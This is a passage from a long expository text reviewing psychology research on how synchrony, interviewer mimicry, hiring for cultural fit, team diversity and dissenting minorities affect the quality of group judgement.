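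In about three quarters of such experiments, the experimenters knew which participants were expected to feel close, and may have treated them more warmly. Rennung and Göritz found that the effect on attitudes was larger by 0.29 when experimenters knew the hypothesis, although some effect remained when they did not. The effect on behaviour is less certain. Atwood, Schachner and Mehr (2022), in *Expectancy Effects Threaten the Inferential Validity of Synchrony-Prosociality Research*, point out that it could not be distinguished from zero when experimenters did not know who was in which condition. They also describe two attempts by Schachner and Garvin to repeat one of Wiltermuth and Heath's experiments while keeping experimenters unaware of the conditions. Synchrony did not increase cooperation, trust or conformity in either attempt.

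A single failed replication proves little in this field, because the experiments are small. The median experiment in the meta-analysis had 48 participants, and one that compares two groups of 24 would detect an effect of 0.48 only a little more than a third of the time. But these failures fit the pattern in the meta-analysis, so they are harder to attribute to chance.

Participants may have expectations too. Atwood and colleagues described the campus walk to 216 people and asked them how the walkers would feel afterwards. These people expected those who had walked in step to feel more connected, more trusting and more like a team, but no happier. The original walkers had reported the same pattern, with differences of about the same size. Perhaps they were only reporting how they thought marching ought to make people feel. But people may also expect marching to bring others together because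 they have danced or sung in a choir and noticed that doing so brought them closer to others. Atwood and colleagues doubt that people know themselves this well, but they accept that synchrony may have a real effect that expectations exaggerate.

### Duller stories and quieter dissenters

Most of this research treats closeness as a benefit. Gelfand, Caluori and colleagues (2020) looked for its costs in *The cultural evolutionary trade-off of ritualistic synchrony*. In their first study, 149 people in 42 groups of three or four walked around campus for seven or eight minutes, either in step with the experimenter or at their own pace. Each group then wrote a story together, and two raters who did not know which groups had walked in step judged the stories.

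The marchers wrote less creative stories, with more typical characters and less innovative plots. The two sets of stories did not differ reliably in length or complexity. The evidence for the difference in creativity is weak (p = 0.04), and the 95% confidence interval runs from almost no effect to about twice the estimate. If marching had no effect, there would still be about a 12% chance of getting at least one p value this low across three unrelated measures. However, Gelfand and colleagues had expected the difference to be in creativity.

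A dull story is not an error of judgement, so their second study matters more here. For six minutes, 278 people in 80 groups chanted one-syllable words. In some groups everyone chanted the same words, and in the others each person chanted different ones. The groups then had to choose between companies. One member of each group, picked at random, had received fuller information than the rest and so had reason to disagree with them. This table shows what that member did:

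| Behaviour of the informed member | Group had chanted the same words | Group had chanted different words |
|---|---|---|
| Shared the extra information | 44.7% | 78.6% |
| Argued for their own choice at least once | 78.9% | 100% |
| Average number of times they repeated the argument | 2.2 | 3.4 |

These differences are larger than the one in the first study, and the statistical evidence for them is much stronger, with p values of 0.002 for the first two rows and 0.006 for the third. The sample is still modest. The first row compares 17 of 38 groups with 33 of 42, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 14 to 54 percentage points.

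When the informed member kept quiet, the others had to judge from the same incomplete facts, so they would tend to make the same errors. A secret ballot would do little to correct this, because although it would record the informed member's vote, the others would still not have heard the reasons for it.

Gelfand and colleagues conclude that synchrony suppresses healthy dissent. But members of the comparison groups had just spent six minutes saying one word while their neighbours said another, which gave them some practice at ignoring a group. Without a third set of groups that did not chant at all, we can't tell how much of the gap came from synchrony making people quieter and how much from chanting out of step making them bolder. The reported results also cover what the informed member said, not whether the group chose the right company.

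Gelfand and colleagues see these effects as part of a trade-off. Having fewer objections may help a group that must agree quickly, but it harms one that needs to weigh evidence. They compare synchrony with strict social norms, which are more common in countries with a history of natural disasters, disease, scarcity and invasion. In the Trobriand Islands, for instance, synchronised rituals were most common among groups that fished in the open sea, which was much more dangerous than fishing in the lagoon. Such cases make the idea plausible but are weak tests of it. Gelfand and colleagues also cite experiments in which synchrony failed to improve performance on complex tasks that required each member to do something different.

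### Copying preferences and obeying orders

Other experiments suggest that synchrony makes people more likely to go along with others. Gelfand and colleagues describe research by Dong, Dai and Wyer (2015) in which people who had moved in synchrony were more likely to copy the majority's opinion when choosing products, and less likely to follow their own preferences. Conforming in this way is not necessarily a mistake. As with the songs in Salganik's experiments, there is no correct favourite, and someone who cares little about the choice loses little by copying. But a group that wants to know what its members like would learn less from asking them if they copy the majority.

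In one of two experiments on harmful requests that Scott Wiltermuth reported in 2012, participants walked with an experimenter in step, in alternation or normally, and the experimenter then asked them to put live pill-bugs into a grinder. Those who had walked in step with that experimenter killed the most. People who had walked in step with a different experimenter killed fewer, so synchrony made people more obedient to the person they had walked with rather than more obedient in general.

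In the other experiment, groups of three swung cups to music in time with each other, swung them out of time, or held them still. Afterwards they could choose what the next group would listen to, and one of the three, who was secretly working for Wiltermuth, asked the others to choose a blast of noise. People who had moved in time were more likely to agree.

Wiltermuth's experiments are better evidence about what people will do for a companion than about what they believe, because someone can grind up a bug on request without changing their mind about whether it is right.

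### From closeness to silence

Together, these findings suggest how marching might lead to a bad decision. Moving in time makes people feel close. They may then find disagreement more unpleasant, or trust the others' opinions more, so a member with different information says less and the group decides without it. Researchers have measured the closeness fairly often, and Gelfand and colleagues measured the silence, but the link between the two is mostly a guess.

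The closest evidence comes from *The Effects of Synchrony on Group Moral Hypocrisy* (Chvaja, Kundt and Lang, 2020). In this study, 129 students made hand movements either alone or along with a man on a video that they believed was live. The man either kept in time with them or made frequent mistakes. The students later watched him cheat by taking a 10-minute task and leaving the next participant the 40-minute task that a randomiser had given him. On a scale from 1 (unfair) to 9 (fair), students who had moved in time with him rated his behaviour 5.7 on average, compared with 4.8 among those who had seen him make frequent mistakes and 4.5 among those who had moved alone.

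Chvaja and colleagues had some students move alone, and this comparison showed that synchrony had made people more lenient, not just that a clumsy partner had made them harsher. The feeling of being a unit with the man statistically accounted for the effect. But the researchers only measured this feeling and did not manipulate it, so something that accompanied it may have been responsible. The study also looked at forgiving a partner, which is different from withholding a fact he would rather not hear.

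In Wiltermuth's noise experiment, closeness explained part of the extra compliance, but in many other experiments it explained none of synchrony's effect. Cross and colleagues describe pairs who moved joysticks together and then cooperated more without feeling any closer, and dancers who felt closer but cooperated no more than others. They think synchrony works mainly by making people see themselves as members of a group and less as individuals. If so, moving in step could make people less likely to speak up even when they don't feel any closer to the group.

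Closeness might even have the opposite effect. Someone may find it easier to tell her colleagues they are wrong if she trusts them not to hold it against her.

### Heart rates in a group that has to pool its facts

Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt (2024), in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, expected closeness to help in this way. They put strangers in groups of three to six and gave them up to 15 minutes to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. The task was a *hidden profile*, in which the best option shows only when members pool facts that each of them holds alone. The participants knew that every fact counted equally. Subtracting each candidate's bad points from the good ones gives these totals:

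| Facts considered | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that every member had | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Those of a member who also had private facts | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| All the facts together | 6 | 3 | 3 |

No member could see alone that A was best. Of the 44 groups in the main analysis, 23 chose A.

Everyone wore a heart-rate monitor, first while sitting in silence and then during the discussion. Sharika and colleagues calculated how often each group's combined pattern of heart rates returned to an earlier state and how long it stayed there. A simple program then predicted whether each group had succeeded, based on the five groups most like it. Its median accuracy was 73% with heart rates from the discussion, 60% with those from the silent period, and 53% with members' own ratings of how well they had worked together. Always guessing that the group had succeeded would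 have been right 52% of the time.

These results are promising but less solid than they look. Each test used about 15 groups, so the typical difference between discussion and silence was 11 correct predictions against nine. The published p values are extremely small, but they come from dividing the same 44 groups in hundreds of different ways, and those divisions aren't independent tests. Sharika and colleagues call for replication with a larger sample.

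In Wharton Magazine's *Does Group Performance Improve When Hearts Synchronize*, Platt says that committees were more likely to decide correctly when their heart rates were more closely aligned, but he and his colleagues note in the research paper that the program's success did not depend on high or low values of the measures as such. The measures also do not require everyone's heart rate to rise and fall together. If one member's heart rate regularly rose as another's fell, the group's pattern would repeat just as well.

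### Synchrony as a cause and as a by-product

Gelfand and colleagues instructed their groups to move or chant in time before giving them anything to discuss. In Sharika and colleagues' groups, any synchrony arose while people were talking and listening. The two results can therefore both be right. Making people act alike may discourage them from disagreeing, while people who follow a discussion closely may come to share its rhythm even as they disagree.

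Shared attention is a likely source of this second kind of synchrony. Hedrih (2026), in *People in close proximity to each other synchronize their heart rates*, describes a study of three group trips to New York, in which people's heart rates aligned when they were near each other and attending to the same things. Hoehl, Fairhurst and Schirmer (2020), in *Interactional synchrony*, prefer to keep that term for people who adjust to one another, rather than people who respond to the same stimulus, such as viewers of the same film. In a meeting, mutual adjustment and shared responses are hard to separate. Suppose one member reveals a serious flaw in the favourite candidate. The news may make everyone's heart rate jump and may also lead the group to choose correctly. Heart-rate synchrony would then predict success without contributing to it.

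Working well together can also produce synchrony. In *Work together, move together*, Scheer, Bowling and colleagues (2025) had pairs of strangers do jigsaw puzzles for ten minutes and then jump on trampolines facing each other. Pairs who had worked on one puzzle together jumped more in time with each other than pairs who had worked on separate ones. How well the two expected to get on before they started had a stronger effect, and with only 32 pairs in the analysis, the two influences are hard to separate. But nobody had told the pairs to synchronise, so a good relationship probably came before the shared rhythm.

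Imposed synchrony can sometimes help a group think. Scheer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were better at solving a verbal problem together after being told to move in time. They also cite evidence that pairs who coordinated their movements more while working on a problem were more likely to solve it, but only if no experimenter had given them a movement task beforehand. A plausible reason is that people who fall into step unprompted are usually paying attention to each other, whereas people who have just done a movement task may move together whether or not they are listening.

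## How mirroring and selection in hiring make groups alike

People who get on well often fall into a shared rhythm. They also copy one another's posture, gestures and way of speaking, usually without noticing. Psychologists call this copying *mimicry*, and in a job interview it could help candidates who resemble the interviewer. In one account of how organisations become uniform, candidates adapt to interviewers and get better ratings for it, interviewers choose people like themselves, and employees who don't fit in leave. On this account, those who remain are alike, so they make the same mistakes and judge badly as a group. There is good evidence that candidates adapt and that some interviewers look for people like themselves, but the evidence that the resulting groups judge worse is much weaker.

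### Copying and being liked

The best-known experiments on mimicry are by the psychologists Tanya Chartrand and John Bargh (1999). In the first, 35 students took turns describing photographs with two strangers secretly working for the experimenters. One stranger kept rubbing their face and the other kept shaking a foot. Students rubbed their faces more with the face-rubber and shook their feet more with the foot-shaker, though the evidence for foot-shaking was borderline (p = 0.06). They also copied strangers who never smiled, so they were not simply trying to befriend someone who seemed nice.

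In the second experiment, students rated strangers who had copied them 6.6 out of 9 for likeability, and strangers who hadn't 5.9. But the strangers who didn't copy sat in a neutral position with both feet on the floor. Someone who hardly moves during a conversation may seem cold, so the difference could come from stiffness making people less likeable rather than mimicry making them more likeable.

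Bretter (2021), in *The Effects of Non-Verbal Mimicry*, separated the two. In this experiment, 203 female students had a five-minute interview about feminism with a male experimenter. He copied their movements, moved naturally without copying them, or sat still with his hands on his lap. Beforehand, the students read one of two introductions. In one he studied economics and liked the gym, rugby and beer. In the other he studied psychology and liked reading, horse riding and cappuccino. This table shows how likeable they found him on a scale from 1 to 7:

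| What the interviewer did | Economics and rugby | Psychology and horse riding |
|---|---|---|
| Copied the student | 5.24 | 5.88 |
| Moved naturally | 5.36 | 5.75 |
| Sat still | 4.49 | 5.59 |

Copying was no better than moving naturally. The only reliable effect of the interviewer's movements on liking was that the rugby player scored almost a full point lower when he sat still. The movements made no reliable difference to how competent or trustworthy the students thought the interviewer was.

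A later paper, *The effect of non-verbal mimicry on evaluations in interactions* (Bretter, Unsworth and Robinson, 2024), gives a more favourable impression of mimicry. In its two experiments, students liked the interviewer more when he copied them than when he sat still. In the first, they also found him more competent. The second appears to be the experiment from the thesis without the students who saw him move naturally. A note in the paper mentions an additional condition, which it says served an unrelated research question. The interviewer was a member of the research team and knew what it expected to find, a weakness that many synchrony experiments share.

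A computer-generated character can mimic people without the expectations a human mimic might have. Hale and Hamilton (2016), in *Testing the relationship between mimicry, trust and rapport in virtual reality conversations*, had people describe photographs to characters that either copied their head and body movements after a short delay or replayed natural movements recorded earlier. In the first study, 50 people felt slightly more rapport with the characters that copied them, but did not trust them more or feel more similar to them. In a preregistered second study with 40 people, Hale and Hamilton found no reliable effect on rapport, liking or trust.

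Candidates who deliberately copy an interviewer also run some risks. When the characters in the first study copied people after one second, 11 of 36 people noticed, compared with 1 of 26 when the delay was three seconds. Which hand the candidate uses may also matter. People usually copy as a mirror would, moving the left hand when the person opposite moves the right. *The Reverse Chameleon Effect* reports negative social consequences when people copy with the same hand instead. Relaxing would probably help a candidate more than copying.

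### How interviewers draw out the candidate they expect

Candidates also respond to how warmly an interviewer treats them. *The nonverbal mediation of self-fulfilling prophecies in interracial interaction* (Word, Zanna and Cooper, 1974) reports two experiments on this treatment and its effects. In the first, white interviewers were more distant with black candidates than with white ones, gave the black candidates less time and made more speech errors with them. In the second, trained interviewers treated some white candidates this way and others more warmly. Judges thought the candidates treated distantly performed worse. These candidates also sat further from their interviewers and rated them as less adequate and less friendly.

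An interviewer who expects little of a candidate can therefore cause the poor performance that seems to confirm her expectation. If interviewers are warmer to people from their own background, those people will perform better, and an employer who hires purely on performance may still end up with a uniform workforce. These were small experiments from half a century ago, and we can't infer from them how large the effect is in hiring today. But the second experiment changed only the interviewers' manner, so differences between black and white candidates cannot explain its result.

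Wilhelmy, Roulin and Wingate (2020), in *Does It Take Two to Tango?*, studied what interviewers and applicants say in job interviews. They obtained recordings of 30 real interviews in which business students at a Canadian university applied for four-month work placements. They classified 6,290 turns of speech and marked every remark that promoted the speaker, the other person, or the job and its organisation.

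Candidates mostly responded to interviewers' promotional remarks with a complementary kind of remark rather than copying them. The odds that candidates promoted themselves were 3.6 times as high after an interviewer had praised them as after other promotional remarks. When interviewers talked about their own merits, the odds that candidates praised them roughly doubled. Candidates did copy interviewers when the subject was the organisation. Candidates adapted in all three ways, while interviewers reliably adapted only by praising candidates who had just promoted themselves. We would expect this if the person who wants the job has more reason to adapt. These exchanges were a small part of the interviews, though, since only 12% of pairs of consecutive turns had a promotional remark in both.

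Wilhelmy and her co-authors then tested whether interviewers cause these responses, using practice interviews with 120 job-seekers in Switzerland. The interviewers followed a script in which they praised the candidate, themselves or the company before asking their questions. During this small talk, candidates made an average of 5.7 self-promoting remarks when the interviewer praised them and 2.6 when the interviewer boasted. But the script made no difference to how much they promoted themselves when answering the interview questions.

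### Whether adapting pays

In the Swiss interviews, candidates who gave more fitting replies did better on only one measure, a detailed score for their answers to the questions. They did not feel better afterwards, and interviewers neither liked them more nor rated their overall performance higher. The people who scored the answers saw only those answers, not the exchanges of praise, so the fitting replies can't have charmed them. Perhaps people who listen carefully give both fitting replies and good answers.

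Interviewers' overall ratings correlated with the amount of self-promotion (0.27) but hardly at all with the amount of praise for the interviewer (0.04). Chad Higgins and Timothy Judge (2004) found nearly the opposite in a field study of real recruitment. *Ingratiation*, such as praising recruiters or agreeing with them, made recruiters think that a candidate would fit in, and they were then more likely to recommend hiring them. Self-promotion had weak effects.

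The two studies may disagree because the Swiss interviewers had no job to fill. A recruiter who will work with the new hire, or answer to colleagues who will, has more reason to care about fit than someone giving feedback on a practice interview. The Swiss interviewers were also reading from a script that invited praise, so they may not have taken the praise personally. Neither study shows that flattery works in general.

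### Playing to an assessor nobody has met

Candidates can adapt to an assessor before the interview if they think they know which traits will help them. Across 12 studies with 13,342 people, candidates presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they believed an AI was assessing them (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025, *AI assessment changes human behavior*).

In one study, people rated how analytically they approach tasks on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who had heard nothing about an assessment averaged 5.42, those who expected a human assessor 5.60 and those who expected an AI 5.85. People raised their ratings more than twice as much for an AI as for a human. If an employer accepted only people who scored above 6, 27% of participants would have qualified only when they expected an AI to assess them.

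The effect seems to come from people's beliefs about what AI values. When Goergen and colleagues asked people to write down why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition, the effect disappeared and even reversed slightly. Telling people that an AI would assess them first but a human would make the final decision reduced the effect without removing it. Most of these studies used online volunteers and imaginary or small rewards. In a more realistic test, 278 freelancers applied for an event-planning job, and the difference was in the same direction (4.41 against 4.02), though the researchers could not guarantee that the two groups were comparable.

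Candidates who adapt their applications to what an employer wants could make its workforce less uniform. If everyone claims to be analytical, the employer learns less from the claim about who really is, so the people it hires will differ more than their applications suggest. Similarly, when candidates adapt to a human interviewer who wants colleagues like herself, she may end up with colleagues who are good at seeming like her. To make the group more alike, an employer has to select for similarities that are hard to fake.

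### Choosing people like oneself

Some employers select for hobbies, schools and manners, which are harder to fake than an answer on a questionnaire. The sociologist Lauren Rivera (2012) interviewed 120 people involved in hiring at elite law firms, investment banks and consulting firms, and observed recruitment inside one firm. More than half of the interviewees considered cultural fit the most important criterion in a job interview. They took fit to mean similar leisure pursuits, experiences and ways of presenting oneself. Some asked themselves whether they would enjoy being stuck at an airport with the candidate. Rivera calls selecting for this similarity *cultural matching*, and found that it often outweighed concerns about how productive a candidate would be.

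This is strong evidence about what the evaluators wanted, since they had no obvious reason to exaggerate how much they cared about hobbies. But it comes from a few unusual industries, where new recruits work long hours together and most applicants who reach an interview already have excellent grades. When all the candidates seem able to do the job, the firm may lose little individual ability by choosing the most congenial one. Its judgement as a group can still suffer if people who share hobbies and schools also share blind spots, which Rivera's study was not designed to test.

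### How people leave, and what remains

In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider made hiring part of a broader theory, the *attraction–selection–attrition* model. People apply to organisations that suit them, organisations choose applicants who seem to fit, and those who turn out not to fit leave. Schneider concluded that organisations become more uniform over time and may then struggle to adapt when the world changes.

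Departures matter because a preference for hiring one's own kind slows mixing but does not prevent it. Suppose two kinds of people, A and B, are equally common among qualified applicants. An employee picked at random makes each hire and chooses someone of her own kind 70% of the time. If 90% of the staff are As, the share of As among new hires is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66%. This is below 90%, so the share of As on the staff falls, and it keeps falling until the two kinds are equally common.

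Suppose that Bs leave twice as fast as As, perhaps because they feel out of place. The share of As then settles at 75%, because at that point As make up 60% of both new hires and leavers. If only As make hiring decisions, the share settles at 82%. So an organisation whose members hire their own kind may still become mixed if it keeps the people who differ, but it becomes more uniform if only the dominant kind does the hiring.

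Research supports parts of this model. In 1998 Schneider and colleagues compared the personalities of about 13,000 managers in 142 organisations. As the model predicts, managers resembled others in their own organisation more than chance would explain, but a comparison at one time cannot show that the organisations were becoming more uniform. In 2005 Amy Kristof-Brown and colleagues combined earlier studies and found that people who fitted their organisation better were less likely to want to leave (a correlation of −0.35). The link with actually leaving was much weaker (−0.14), probably because people also need somewhere else to go.

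Newcomers might also grow more like their colleagues by copying them. Neville, Drury and colleagues (2020), in *Self-categorization as a basis of behavioural mimicry*, tested whether people copy their own group more than others. At the Science Museum in London, 965 visitors each moved a red or blue dot around a shared screen. The researchers assigned the colours at random but told visitors that the groups reflected their tastes or personalities. Visitors followed the movements of dots in their own colour, including aimless fidgeting, but did not follow their group when choosing between options such as the power of flight and invisibility. A brief game with strangers is a poor model of years in an office, but it shows that people can copy how their group behaves without adopting its preferences.

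### Value-alignment among effective altruists

An organisation may also want its members to share its aims. Zoe Cremer criticised this preference in an essay on effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. People in the movement often look for colleagues who are "value-aligned". Cremer accepts that this makes work faster, because people don't have to keep arguing about the basics, but thinks it makes the movement less able to notice its own mistakes.

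Her argument resembles Schneider's model but also explains why insiders keep quiet. Leaders at a few central organisations hire and fund people who think as they do. The movement admires intelligence so much that anyone who questions a leader's basic assumptions risks looking as if she has not understood them. Minor criticism is welcome and makes everyone feel open-minded. Members trust one another more than outside experts, so they can easily dismiss outside critics. People who feel out of place leave or never join, and those who remain have even less reason to doubt their shared beliefs.

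Cremer's main figures concern ethics. In a 2019 survey, 81% of effective altruists favoured consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an action depends on its results, compared with 23% of professional philosophers. The comparison is a little unfair, because a third of the philosophers chose none of the three main theories. Among those who did choose one, 89% of effective altruists and 35% of philosophers were consequentialists, so the gap is still large.

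The gap does not show that the movement made people alike, because a movement devoted to doing the most good will naturally attract people who judge actions by their results. Earlier figures were 69% in 2014 and 2015 and 64% in 2017, so there was no steady rise as Cremer's mechanism would produce. Cremer herself mentions another possibility, that consequentialism is correct and effective altruists are better at recognising it. She also says that there is little data on whether members think alike in other ways, and that she relies largely on her own experience from 2015 to 2020. Her essay is best read as a plausible account of how a group could lose its critics, based on what she believes she saw.

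Others in the movement defend hiring for shared aims. Some work is hard to monitor, because a manager cannot easily tell whether a researcher has looked for the best answer or the most convenient one. Someone who cares about the result needs less supervision. She may also be more willing to object to a bad decision, because she cares more about the cause than about avoiding conflict. If that is right, shared aims can produce more criticism.

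Much of this disagreement depends on what people mean by "value-aligned". In *What actually is "value-alignment"?*, an anonymous group called ConcernedEAs argues that in practice it means accepting a package of views, including utilitarianism, particular methods of reasoning and a particular approach to the risk of human extinction. One reader replied that this misuses the term, and that a person is aligned if she places some value on helping others and thinks helping more is better than helping less. By this definition, even a socialist who sabotages aid shipments would qualify if he sincerely believed that sabotage helped most and would stop if the evidence changed his mind.

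Hiring people who fit the reader's definition would leave them free to disagree about nearly every question of fact. Requiring them to accept the whole set of views would take away that freedom and would probably select people who have read the same books and trust the same authors.

### Likeness of background, values and errors

A group's accuracy depends on whether its members make the same errors, and shared backgrounds or values matter only to the extent that they cause this. Ten people who all want to save as many lives as possible can still make independent estimates of what a malaria programme costs, unless they all learned the same estimation method. But ten people of different ages and nationalities may all repeat an error from the same textbook.

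Choosing a colleague who tends to agree with you can lead to worse joint estimates than choosing a less accurate one whose errors are unrelated to yours. Suppose an analyst's estimates are typically off by 10, and she is choosing a colleague whose estimates she will average with her own. The first candidate is also typically off by 10, and his errors have a correlation of 0.8 with hers. The second is typically off by 12, but his errors are unrelated to hers. Averaging with the first candidate reduces the typical error only to 9.5, while averaging with the second reduces it to 7.8. Yet the first candidate would probably do better at the interview, because he is more accurate and his estimates typically differ from hers by about 6, compared with 16 for the second.

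### When different methods beat better ones

Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004) made a bolder claim for diversity. In their computer simulation, problem-solvers search a ring of 2,000 random numbers for the highest one. Each solver has three step sizes, such as 3, 7 and 10. She looks 3 places ahead and moves there if the number is higher, then tries 7 and 10, and repeats the three steps until none of them finds a higher number. In a team, the next person continues from where she stopped, and the search ends when no member can find a higher number.

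Hong and Page compared a team of the ten best individual searchers with a team of ten picked at random. In one version, the random team averaged 94.5 out of 100 and the team of best searchers averaged 92.6. The best searchers tended to use similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places.

They also proved a theorem, which rests on four main assumptions:

- nobody ever makes a solution worse;
- nobody can always find the best solution alone;
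- wherever the group gets stuck short of the best solution, some possible member could improve on it;
- one type of problem-solver is better on average than all others.

If the pool of candidates is large enough, a sufficiently large random group beats an equally large group of the best individuals. In outline, the proof is that a very large pool contains many copies of the best type, so the group of the best individuals consists entirely of copies. When one of them gets stuck, they all do. A large random group contains every type, so somebody can always make progress until the group reaches the best solution.

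The mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014) objected that the theorem is trivial. It assumes that one group never gets stuck, then compares it with many copies of one person who sometimes does. She also gave a counterexample to the published version, though an extra assumption fixes the theorem. She argued that the random team did well in the simulation because of randomness, which computer scientists already knew is often useful in search, and not because of diversity.

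In reply, the philosopher Daniel Singer (2019) defended diversity as the explanation, arguing that picking people at random helps because it tends to bring different methods together. On Hong and Page's ring, neighbouring numbers are unrelated, so skill at searching one ring doesn't predict skill at searching another. When Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) made the numbers vary more smoothly, as the quality of similar solutions often does in real life, teams of the best searchers could do better than random ones.

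Thompson is right that the theorem does not justify hiring for variety over ability, because its result depends almost entirely on its assumptions. A team of copies of one person is an extreme case of uniformity, and real experts differ from one another. But the simulation illustrates a problem with ranking candidates one at a time, which is that the ranking measures how good each person is alone and not whether the next hire would notice what the others have missed.

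Hong and Page's problem-solvers also agree completely about what counts as a better solution. If they valued different things, one might undo another's progress. The model therefore fits fairly well with the defence of value-alignment in hiring, because it combines a shared aim with different methods. It also assumes that everyone recognises an improvement once somebody finds it. This makes the task different from averaging estimates or voting, where nobody may be able to tell who is right.

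### Diverse teams at work

The largest meta-analysis of team diversity and performance, by Lukas Wallrich and colleagues (2024), combined 2,638 results from 615 reports. Teams performed slightly better on average when their members differed more in demographic characteristics, in job-related ones such as profession, or in ways of thinking. All three correlations were below 0.1. With a correlation of 0.1, a team of above-average diversity has about a 53% chance of above-average performance. The correlations were somewhat larger for complex tasks and creative work.

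Hans van Dijk and colleagues (2012) found that demographic diversity appeared to harm team performance when people rated it subjectively, but not when researchers used objective measures. Some raters may have expected less of mixed teams, much as the interviewers in Word, Zanna and Cooper's first experiment seem to have expected less of black candidates.

These small averages count against the claim that varied teams reliably judge better, and also against the claim that variety generally makes judgement worse. Benefits and drawbacks may nearly cancel out, since people with different training can correct one another's errors but may also misunderstand one another more often. Most of the studies are also correlational, so any link may exist because successful organisations were better able to attract varied staff.

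The meta-analyses are a weak test of whether uniform groups make worse judgements. Performance at work also depends on other things, such as effort and coordination, and a team's mix of ages or professions is only a rough guide to whether its members make the same mistakes. An employer could check for shared mistakes more directly by giving staff and candidates the same questions, with known answers, and seeing who gets the same ones wrong.

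## What a dissenting minority does for a group

Experiments suggest that a single dissenter can affect a group's judgement in three ways. She can free others to say what they already think, lead them to consider the question more broadly, or win them over to her view. Winning them over helps only if she is right, but the other two effects can help even when she is wrong.

### One ally against the majority

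In later versions of his line experiment, Asch gave the student an ally, who was either another real participant or a helper told to answer correctly. Students with an ally made a quarter as many errors as those who faced the majority alone. They felt warmly towards him but denied that he was the reason for their independence.

A truthful ally breaks the majority's unanimity and also supports the right answer. To find out which mattered, Asch tried dissenters who also gave wrong answers. In some groups the majority chose the worst line and the dissenter chose one closer to the right length. The majority's effect fell by about a third, and most students who still erred made the smaller mistake. In other groups the dissenter chose the worst line and the majority chose the closer one. Errors then fell to 9%, about as low as with a truthful ally.

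The students with the extreme dissenter can't have been relying on his eyesight. Hearing someone else disagree with the majority seems to have been enough to reduce conformity. The moderate dissenter may have reduced it less because his answer offered a compromise between the majority's answer and the correct one.

Vernon Allen and John Levine (1969) found that a dissenter whose answer was even further off than the majority's reduced conformity on questions of perception and fact. On matters of opinion, such as taste or politics, people needed a partner who shared their view to help them resist the majority.

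An ally gives people little lasting protection against group pressure if he later joins the majority. In another of Asch's experiments, the ally answered correctly for the first six trials, and 18 of 27 students made no errors in those trials. When he then joined the majority, students gave in about as often as if they had never had an ally. Errors rose less when he left for an appointment with the dean instead.

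An ally like this can prompt members to share information they were holding back, even though he adds none himself. Suppose three of nine committee members privately doubt a plan, and two of them will say so only if somebody else does first. The vote is six to three if the third speaks up and nine to none if she keeps quiet. A secret ballot would reveal the same three votes, but an open dissenter may also draw out the reasons behind them. The informed members who kept quiet after chanting with their groups had no such ally.

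### Looking further than the majority did

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth proposed that dissenters also change how other people think. In her theory, people who disagree with a majority worry that they are wrong and fear disapproval, and this stress narrows their attention to the majority's answer. Disagreeing with a minority is less threatening. People assume at first that the minority is mistaken, but its persistence makes them re-examine the question, and they may notice things that neither they nor the minority had seen.

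*Minority Influence* (Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues, 2016) describes how Nemeth and Joel Wachtler tested this in 1983. Groups of six people looked at a simple figure and six more complicated ones, three of which contained it. Helpers working for the experimenters all picked an easy figure and the same difficult one. The helpers were a majority of four in some groups and a minority of two in others.

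Participants were more likely to give exactly the same two answers as the experimenters' helpers when the helpers were in the majority. When the helpers were in the minority, participants found more correct figures that the helpers had not mentioned, without adding more wrong ones. This happened whether the helpers were right or wrong about the difficult figure.

But the two kinds of group also differed in their number of real participants. A participant who faced four helpers sat with one other real participant, while one who faced two helpers sat with three. Some of the extra answers may have come from sitting with more people who were thinking for themselves.

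In related experiments, people who had encountered a dissenting minority came up with more original word associations, remembered more words from a recording and looked for information on all sides of an issue. Most of this research measured what individuals did after they encountered a different opinion. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) points out that discussing opposing views in a group may have different effects, and that more creative solutions are not necessarily better ones.

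### Calling blue slides green

In 1969 Serge Moscovici, Elisabeth Lage and Martine Naffrechoux reversed Asch's experiment by having a minority give the wrong answers. Four real participants and two helpers passed a colour vision test in front of one another, then judged the colour of 36 blue slides that differed only in brightness. When the helpers called every slide green, the participants said green 8.42% of the time, or about three slides each on average. People who judged the slides without any helpers said green 0.25% of the time.

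Moscovici thought the helpers succeeded because they were consistent, which made them seem confident and committed. When they said green for only two thirds of the slides, participants said it just 1.25% of the time. Moscovici and Lage repeated the experiment in 1976 and added groups in which the helpers were the majority. This table shows how often the participants said green:

| Helpers | Always said green | Sometimes said blue |
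|---|---|---|
| Two helpers, four participants | 10.07% | 0.75% |
| Four helpers, two participants | 40.16% | 12.07% |

A consistent minority has a real but small effect. It had slightly less influence than a majority that contradicted itself.

Consistency also involves more than repetition. In a 1974 experiment by Nemeth and colleagues, helpers who said green for bright slides and green-blue for dim ones, or the reverse, had more influence than helpers who always said green. Their varied answers appeared to respond to a real difference between the slides. Gabriel Mugny found that people moved further towards political minorities that made some concessions than towards those that refused to compromise on anything.

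After the slides, each participant sorted colours ranging from blue to green alone. Those who had faced a consistent minority called more of the colours green than people who had faced no minority, but those who had faced a majority did not. Moscovici drew the larger conclusion that majorities produce public agreement without belief, while minorities produce *conversion*, a private change of mind that people may not admit to.

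Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) tested whether a dissenting minority can change how people see a colour. They used the afterimage that people see on a white screen when a coloured slide disappears, which is yellow-orange after a blue slide and red-purple after a green one. Participants heard the experimenters' helper call blue slides green and were told that either 18% or 82% of earlier participants had agreed with him. Almost nobody started calling the slides green. But when the helper was presented as part of the minority, the afterimages that participants reported moved towards red-purple, as if they now saw the slides as greener.

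Later experiments cast doubt on this. An odd answer probably made people look harder at the slide, whoever gave it. In one replication, the afterimages shifted whether the helper was in the majority or the minority, and in another they shifted only among participants who were suspicious of the experiment. Robin Martin noticed that the original slide let through a good deal of green light, so anyone who looked at it more carefully would see more green. When he used a purer blue slide, the afterimages shifted the other way.

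Wendy Wood and colleagues combined 97 studies of minority influence in 1994. Minorities had the most effect on people's private opinions about issues related to the one they had argued about, and less effect on what people said in public. This supports Moscovici's claim that minorities change private opinions, but not his claim that majorities change only public behaviour, because majorities changed private opinions too.

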